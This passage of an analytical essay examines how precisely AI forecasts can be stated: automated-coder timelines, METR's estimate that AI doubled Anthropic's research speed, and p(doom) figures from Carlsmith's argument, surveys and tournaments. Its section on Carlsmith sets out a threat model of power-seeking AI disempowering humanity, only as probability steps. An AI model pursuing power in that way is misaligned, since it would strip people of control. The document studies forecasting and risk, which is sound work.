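| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people using the same model and evidence have median forecasts that span 26 months. Even the year is spuriously precise, because an equally defensible method would change it. A reader of the post remarked that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for a later milestone had not moved closer together as the dates approached, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

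October 2070 is the least defensible date in the table, as Halstead's forecast shows. He gives the automated coder an 80% chance of arriving by January 2035 and a 90% chance by January 2050, so each percentage point between those dates covers an average of 18 months. To name the month, a forecaster would need to know the probability to about a twentieth of a percentage point. Lifland's forecast extends even further, so "after 2050" would have been as informative.

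Month-level precision is easier to defend near the middle of Kokotajlo's forecast. He moved the model's date one month earlier to account for *AI 2027*'s pace. The probability in his forecast rises by 40 percentage points between January and November 2027, or about 4 a month, so the adjustment is like changing a 50% probability to 54%. A forecaster may reasonably want to record a change that small, and rounding to the nearest year would erase it. But it is far smaller than his revisions, which the project publishes every few months.

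In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April they were mid-2028 and mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change partly to new METR results, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At 4 months per doubling and without acceleration, that reduction alone makes the forecast date more than six months earlier. The August medians were several months earlier than April's, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again in November (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

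Other forecasters have revised their dates in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* found that almost everyone it followed moved to later dates during 2025, and that everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Forecasters who react to the same few results and to one another can all be wrong together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

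The same caution applies to the agreement between the project's three methods (uplift, revenue and time horizons), because the same people chose the inputs for all three. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident as a result. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs, except that Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's output when he set his uplift parameters.

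The dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, a condition that is easily lost when they are quoted. The authors settled on this assumption only in August 2026. Before that, their documentation implied that they allowed for such slowdowns, while some of them assumed there would be none. It was therefore unclear what the forecast meant, and a slowdown of even a year would be far larger than the difference between one month and the next.

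### A panel that said 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports far later dates from a survey of a much larger group, made up of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions). The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

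The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. Including the 20% chance that it does not happen this century would move the experts' median from 2050 to around 2057, by a rough interpolation.

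The answer to the panel's question depends on what its members will think as well as on what AI can do. Such questions are easy to misread. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report after mistaking forecasts about shares of the panel for ordinary probabilities.

Kokotajlo's forecast of November 2027 is 22 years earlier than the experts' 2050, and Lifland's is 20 years earlier. Much of the gap exists because the forecasts are for different milestones. The same experts expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028. In April, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of a year, or about 2,000 working hours. That is eight doublings beyond eight hours, which would take a little under three years if each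 doubling took 4 months and nearly five years if each took 7. The experts' 2030 therefore corresponds to an automated coder in about 2033 to 2035. By this estimate, the different milestones account for 15 to 17 years of the gap, and disagreement about coding accounts for only 3 to 7.

The panel may also have been too cautious about coding. Its experts predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed in May. In January, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March she called her software forecasts "much too conservative".

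The forecasts differ much more on the later milestone. The AI Futures Project also forecasts an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter standard than the panel's. In August, Kokotajlo's median for it was less than two and a half years away, so he and the panel's experts differ by more than 20 years on roughly the same milestone. He expects AI that can automate coding to speed up AI research so much that the remaining abilities follow within a year or two, whereas the experts' answers put about 15 years or more between the two milestones.

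## An estimate that AI doubled the pace of research, and the forecast built on it

On November 5, 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Five days later the AI Futures Project converted this into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. Its forecasters then moved their predictions for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027. They define this milestone as when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

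### What METR saw

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x. It gave no probability for that range, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) relabelled it "CI", for confidence interval.

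The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

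It is also unclear whether progress sped up or jumped once, when Anthropic built its first Mythos model. A single jump would be little help in predicting next year's progress. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could support a single jump, but thinks the unreleased models METR added rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fit the data quite well.

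Outsiders can redraw that graph, but they cannot check most of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this information because publishing it could speed up its competitors.

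The guess that AI accounts for "perhaps" 80% of the current acceleration is the hardest part to check. METR called it substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

METR objected to an overly fine distinction in Anthropic's reporting. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's public risk report for August put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No available measurement could separate 1.97 from 2. The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), who works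 at METR but did not work on the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that she thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's range extends well to both sides of 2, so the published evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

### From 2x to 1.7x

To find the speed-up due to AI, a forecaster has to decide what "80% of the acceleration" means. There are at least three defensible answers:

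| Meaning of the 80% | Total 1.3x | Total 2x | Total 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the multiplication: total^0.8 | 1.23x | 1.74x | 2.41x |
| Share of the added speed: 1 + 0.8 × (total − 1) | 1.24x | 1.80x | 2.60x |
| Loss if AI vanished: total / (1 + 0.2 × (total − 1)) | 1.23x | 1.67x | 2.14x |

The bottom row assumes that without AI, only the other fifth of the added speed would remain. Progress would then run at 1.2 times the old rate, and 2 divided by 1.2 is 1.67.

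Lifland and colleagues give 1.7x, which matches 1.74 and 1.67 when rounded, but not 1.80. The three results are close, so the choice of formula hardly matters in the middle of METR's range. The width of that range matters far more, because across it the estimate runs from 1.2x to about 2.4x with the 80% fixed.

The 80% is uncertain too. If AI caused half of the acceleration, its contribution to a total of 2x would be 2^0.5, or about 1.4x. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. Researchers need compute to test ideas in experiments, and METR ruled out faster growth only in the compute used for training. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to give them more compute for experiments, which would also have sped up progress. The dispute is partly about definitions. Someone who credits AI with the extra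 compute, because Anthropic would not have bought it otherwise, could accept Tadepalli's argument and still say 80%.

### The dates that followed

The forecasters estimate that a 1.7x speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It surprised them, since even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts in August, Kokotajlo's, put the chance of reaching at least 1.7x by November below 4%.

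Their existing model simulates many possible futures. To update it, they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and they also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in AI's "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each point on the capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
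| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

("Research taste" is skill at choosing which ideas to test.)

These dates span well over a year, and the earliest was only three months away when the forecasters published it. The predicted date also depends heavily on a second guess, the speed-up in May. When the forecasters kept only runs that also had a 1.2x speed-up in May, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than in most runs that reach 1.7x.

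Their conclusion is much coarser than the table. They all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. These estimates are no more precise than the methods can support, although the post's title, which ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", is much firmer.

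The authors said they published quickly because the topic was urgent. They argued that if such an AI is a year away, companies are not on track to make it safe and should pause or slow down, so a forecast delayed by months of checking would be of little use. They asked for corrections and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They called their attempt to explain why the old model had been wrong "highly preliminary".

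### Other measurements of research speed

Other published figures for AI's effect on research range from a slowdown to 12x, largely because they measure different things.

The 12x comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, in which Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much the best internal model sped up their own work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. The average answer of 4x in Anthropic's April survey is hard to believe if taken literally. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its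 technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, which Redwood considers very unlikely.

Anthropic also counts lines of code, and its engineers produced eight times as many a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the code is as good as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, but others at METR disagree.

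METR's own experiments time people on real tasks. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), although they felt faster (METR, 2025). The 1.2x and 1.04x that Kokotajlo cited come from the follow-up, in which METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less. Both intervals included zero effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the follow-up data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The study missed developers who would not work without AI, it had cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some participants ran several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure the time spent on any one task.

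OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, infers a speed-up of about 1.3x. The calculation uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

To make up for losing 30% of their compute, researchers would have to work (1/0.7)^(0.45/0.55) = 1.34 times as fast. By the same formula, researchers whom AI made seven times as fast would rather lose 91% of their compute than lose the AI. Tadepalli doubts they would say this. But OpenAI's question compares new models with an older one rather than with no AI, so 1.3x probably understates AI's total effect.

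Google DeepMind's evidence is the most similar to METR's, because it also concerns how fast a company's models improve. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the laboratory found no significant speed-up. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). His remark may reflect newer models, but he made it in an interview and it is much less specific than the October figures. Both laboratories' results could be right, since AI could be helping one company more than the other, but DeepMind's steady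 index makes it risky to assume that Anthropic's rate applies to the whole industry.

### At the low end of METR's range

In Cotra's account of the METR report, much depends on where in the range the true value lies. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If compute grows at its usual rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, which implies that software normally supplies half to two-thirds of progress. Experiments need compute as well as people, so in Cotra's simple model, speeding up software by a given factor requires speeding up researchers' labour by roughly the square of that factor.

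Under the same assumptions, an overall speed-up of 1.7x from AI requires researchers to work four to six times as fast. A 1.2x speed-up requires them to work about twice as fast, and a 2.4x speed-up ten to fifteen times as fast. A twofold range for overall progress therefore implies at least a fivefold range for how much AI speeds up researchers. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find, and estimates that doubling overall progress requires researchers to work about 10x as fast, which she notes is close to the 12x in the Slack polls. The agreement is weak support, because she also considers substantially higher or lower values plausible.

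A doubling of researchers' speed would not have surprised anyone at the AI Futures Project. In August Kokotajlo already put the speed-up in coding at 2x, and Lifland and colleagues cited a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. If the overall speed-up is really 1.2x, the low end of METR's range, the report gives little reason to abandon the August forecasts and does not support the claim that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of the August forecasters, gave one a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

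Filtering the model on 1.7x also treats an uncertain estimate as fact. Suppose the August forecast for November had centred on 1.25x, with a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7x, and that the converted range of 1.2x to 2.4x has an 80% chance of containing the truth. If both uncertainties are normal on a logarithmic scale, combining the forecast with the estimate gives about 1.4x. That is probably too low, because METR's figure is a considered judgement that already reflects its staff's initial doubts, and because a model that gave the outcome less than a 4% chance may have been wrong.

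Two methods in the table do not use METR's estimate. The trend in Anthropic's automation gives late 2027, and the trend in staff's own estimates gives mid-2028. With these results, 2027 remains a serious possibility even if METR's figure is too high, but both methods depend on information from the same company, and the second depends on the self-reports that METR distrusts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which fits the full range better than "likely" does. The forecast of AI that automates all white-collar work has even less support. As Tadepalli argues, METR measured progress toward automating AI research, and its report contains no evidence about how quickly other work would be automated afterward.

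## Probabilities of catastrophe from AI

Estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanently take control from humanity, span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Researchers have tried to improve on individual hunches by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an argument, surveying AI researchers and running forecasting tournaments. The resulting figures usually have one or two significant digits, but a change in the method or the wording of the question can change them severalfold.

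### Multiplying the steps of an argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the case for worry into six claims about the world by 2070. Each claim's probability assumes that the earlier claims are true, so multiplying the six gives the probability that all of them are true. The last two columns below show the effect of lowering or raising each of the first five probabilities by 10 percentage points.

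| Claim | Carlsmith | 10 points lower | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans strategically and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
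| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

Few people could defend a guess about 2070 to within 10 points, yet raising every probability by 10 points gives a result nearly seven times as large as lowering every one by 10 points. Changes to the low probabilities matter most, because 10 points is a quarter of 40% but only an eighth of 80%.

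Carlsmith reported the result as about 5% and in May 2022 raised it to above 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps. Raising the first five steps slightly, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, and leaving the rest unchanged would bring the product to 10.0%.

Carlsmith acknowledged that the estimate was unstable. Low and high guesses for the six steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations were salient that day. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the six steps, but said the estimate was too noisy for such a small difference to matter.

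Multiplying the probabilities of each step may also bias the estimate. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the product, an error known as the multiple-stage fallacy. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in three steps, which gave 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%. He also wrote versions that ask for the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which gave about 95%. As Carlsmith admitted, this is weak confirmation, because he was already used to thinking in the original six steps.

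### When each step is a range

Suppose someone thinks each of six steps has a probability of either 90% or 30%, and considers the two equally likely. Each step then averages 60%, and multiplying the six averages gives 4.7%. The median result is only 2.0%, which comes from three steps at 90% and three at 30%. If all six are at 90%, which has a 1 in 64 chance, the result is 53%, and if all six are at 30%, it is 0.07%. The mean over all the combinations is still 4.7%, because a few high results make up for many low ones.

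The results are lopsided because one low probability makes the whole product low, and later steps cannot raise it, since no probability exceeds 100%. Bates, a health economist, based the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* on this effect. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for probabilities for a similar chain of six steps, this time assuming that human-level AI exists. The average answers multiply to 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplying the six. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. Bates's headline figure was their geometric mean, 1.6%. The ordinary mean was much higher, perhaps around 15%.

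The same 42 people's answers can produce 18.7% or 1.6%, depending on how an analyst summarizes them. For someone placing a bet, the ordinary mean is the right summary. If a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, its overall probability is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which Bates used, gives 9%. Geometric means are more defensible for pooling the opinions of several well-informed people. When readers raised this, Bates replied that the spread of results mattered more than any one summary of it, which is a good reason not to quote the 1.6% alone.

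The simulation also assumes that the steps are independent, and Bates warns that the method is "incredibly brittle" when they are not. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to make safe probably also thinks it will be hard to contain. In the example with 90% and 30%, the mean rises from 4.7% to 27% if the six steps are either all high or all low.

### Surveying researchers

The most quoted survey figure is a 5% median from AI Impacts, a research group. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, 15% of those they contacted. They put several versions of the question to different groups:

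| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will they do so within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI do so? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| If machines come to outdo people at every task, will the long-run impact be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

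The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. The tenths of a percentage point are spurious even as a measure of opinion. The answers to the first question have a standard deviation of 23 points, so the 95% interval for the mean of 16.2% is about 15.0% to 17.4%, counting only sampling error.

The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median answer to the question about control was twice as high, and the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. The difference in means is about 2.7 standard errors, too large to attribute comfortably to chance. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one of the first three questions. Naming a specific cause may have made the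 outcome easier to imagine.

The last question had the lowest mean answer, though it should have had the highest, since it covers extinction and other terrible outcomes and assumes that very capable machines exist. Respondents had to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from very good to very bad, which may have lowered the probability they gave the worst one. Grace and colleagues found that the form of the question also affected estimated arrival dates, which were twice as far in the future when they asked for the probability by a given year instead of the year for a given probability.

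An audience at Harvard gave a median answer ten times as high as the original survey's to almost the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee chose the 40% to 60% range before the event. This was not a controlled test of wording, because attendees had chosen to come to an event on the subject and picked from ranges instead of typing a number. The question also had an extra parenthesis about AI development going "unimpeded", and more than two years had passed since the original survey.

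### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get more careful estimates. It had 169 experts and superforecasters make predictions, explain them and try to change one another's minds, with money for those who succeeded. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that the median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more.

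The 0.38% is the median of a set of guesses, not a measurement. One reader calculated from the published data that the middle 90% of all participants' answers ran from about one in a million to 37%, leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero. A 95% interval for a median can still be narrow, because it describes how well the organisers know what the middle participant thinks. If many people give the same round number, the median hardly changes from one sample to another.

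Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument did not materially change either group's views, and suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a 167-fold difference.

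Selection may explain part of the gap. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common among effective altruists. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

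The organisers also found by far the largest effect of question format in a separate survey of college graduates. They asked some people to estimate existential risks from AI as a percentage and others as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, and showed the second group examples of the odds of unlikely events. The answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

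It isn't clear which change was responsible, because the second group saw both a new format and a list of very small numbers. The effect also hasn't been shown in specialists. One of the institute's staff thought it would be weaker among the tournament's participants, who mostly had settled views or were used to probabilities. Grace and colleagues add that the researchers who had thought most about AI risk tended to give higher figures, so a few examples probably wouldn't make them give radically lower ones. But a reader pointed out that even an effect a thousand times smaller than the one in the public survey would matter a great deal.

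### What the participants got right and wrong

Nobody can yet score the predictions for 2100, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
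| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

There is little evidence that the experts' 3% is more reliable than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. More importantly, participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with how large they thought the long-term risks were.

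In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly right. So people who worry about AI don't always exaggerate how fast it improves, but these results don't show whether their probabilities of disaster are accurate.

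Measuring AI progress more accurately would mainly help estimate the first step in Carlsmith's chain, whether very capable AI becomes possible. Raising that step from 65% to certainty would raise the product only from 5.1% to 7.9%. The rest of the disagreement is about whether people will build such systems unsafely and then fail to stop them, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that.

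### Whether governments should use these figures

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can justify a probability by counting accidents among similar drivers, but extinction from AI has no such reference class. They think the proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, are uninformative about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. A good theory can also justify a probability. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. No comparable theory exists for AI, whose risk depends on future technology and on how people govern it.

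The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's track record, which they say nobody can establish for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that showing the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.

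These totals overstate the difficulty because they are calculated for two people forecasting different events. If both forecast the same events, as in the paired comparison that Miller recommends for benchmarks, roughly 100,000 events would be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of them would have true probabilities below 1%. Large errors take even fewer forecasts to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of none happening.

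The harder problem is whether forecasting skill carries over from other events to human extinction. Someone who had forecast hundreds of rare floods and bank failures well would still not have shown any skill at forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such a person to a gifted election forecaster who predicts that aliens will land within a year.

They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives uncertain forecasters a reason to err on the high side, because it imposes an infinite penalty for calling something impossible if it then happens. They conclude that a government that restricts, say, the open release of AI models burdens people who may reasonably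 reject the forecast, and owes them a stronger justification than a guess.

A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in words such as "negligible" that others can't compare or check. Unprecedented events can also be worth forecasting. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while some news outlets were still saying it would not happen. Russia invaded on February 24. This example supports tracking a probability as news comes in, but the forecasters knew the outcome within weeks and could learn from earlier wars and troop movements.

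The reply also argues that people can use numbers to find out why they disagree. In its example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-aided cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. The error supports the reply's argument, though, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" throughout.

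Another objection is that if the figures are too unreliable to justify acting, they are also too unreliable to justify treating the risk as small, and a government that does nothing is in effect betting that it is. Carlsmith also argues that actions express bets, and adds that variation toward higher risk is especially worrying. Someone who gave an even chance to each of the two groups of 22, one at 20% and the other at 0.12%, would have an overall probability of about 10%, which the lower figure barely affects.

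However, this argument depends on the even chance, and Narayanan and Kapoor would ask what justifies it. Without some standard for how much weight an alarming estimate deserves, anyone could influence policy by announcing a large number. The argument does show that an unreliable estimate should not count as zero, but it does not show that the estimate should be 10%.

Many decisions don't depend on which estimate is right. Bates, whose headline figure is one of the lower ones, expects that most work to reduce the risk would be worth its cost at either 1% or 10%, because so little has been done so far. But the estimate does matter for a policy that would be worthwhile at one of the tournament's two medians, 0.4% and 3%, and not at the other. Nothing learned since the tournament shows which median is closer to the truth.

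### Rounding or resilience

Lewis argues for stating even a guessed probability exactly, rather than rounding it, and for giving its resilience, meaning how far it would be expected to move with more evidence or thought. A forecaster who puts the risk of a famine at 12%, for instance, might add that five more hours of work would probably shift the figure by about 6 points. Rounding to "about 10%" discards part of the estimate and still doesn't tell the reader how uncertain it is, because some people who say 10% mean exactly 10%.

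The main evidence against rounding comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Friedman and colleagues rounded participants' forecasts and checked how much accuracy they lost. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. According to Lewis's summary, sorting forecasts into seven bins made everyone's scores significantly worse. Superforecasters also lost accuracy when their forecasts were rounded to the nearest 10 percentage points, but not detectably when rounded to the nearest 5. Other forecasters showed no significant loss even at 10.

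Lewis attributes the missing effects to a lack of data. A forecaster who can't reliably tell 42% from 43% may still be right slightly more often than not about which is higher. The arithmetic supports this. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

If the true probability is 12%, a forecast of 12% has an expected Brier score of 0.1056. Rounding the forecast to 10% worsens the score to 0.1060, a difference of less than half a percent that would take a great many forecasts to detect. A defender of rounding could argue that such a small loss is acceptable if rounding avoids the appearance of overconfidence. Rounding can also improve accuracy when it makes overly extreme forecasts more moderate.

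The tournament results probably don't carry over to extinction. Forecasters in those studies answered questions that were soon resolved, on subjects where past events were some guide. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find. The results show that fine distinctions are informative when forecasters know something about the subject, but they can't establish that anyone knows enough to tell a 3% chance of extinction from a 4% one.

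The Brier score is a poor guide to how far a tiny probability can be rounded. Rounding 0.38% to zero worsens the expected score by less than half a percent, about the same as rounding 12% to 10%, but it removes the risk entirely from any later calculation. For rare events, the ratio between two estimates matters more than the difference in percentage points, so rounding 0.38% to 0.4% is harmless, but a rule such as "round to the nearest 5%" makes no sense.

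Lewis's advice about calculations still holds. If Carlsmith had rounded each step to the nearest 10%, with halves rounded up, the product would have been 6.3% instead of 5.1%, an avoidable error of more than a fifth. But that error is minor compared with the tenfold range that Carlsmith reported for changes of mood, and readers need to know that range most. "About 5%, but anywhere from 1% to 10% depending on the day" is a statement of resilience in Lewis's sense, and it would be nearly as useful with the 5% rounded or omitted.

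Resilience also has a weakness, because an opinion can be stable without much evidence behind it. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds after months of discussion, so both experts and superforecasters could have called their figures highly resilient, even though their medians differed by a factor of eight. Lewis's alternative is to give the range in which one would expect a better forecaster's answer to fall. That would at least prompt an expert who estimated 3% to consider the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it requires some agreement on who the better forecasters are.

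### Bounds and words

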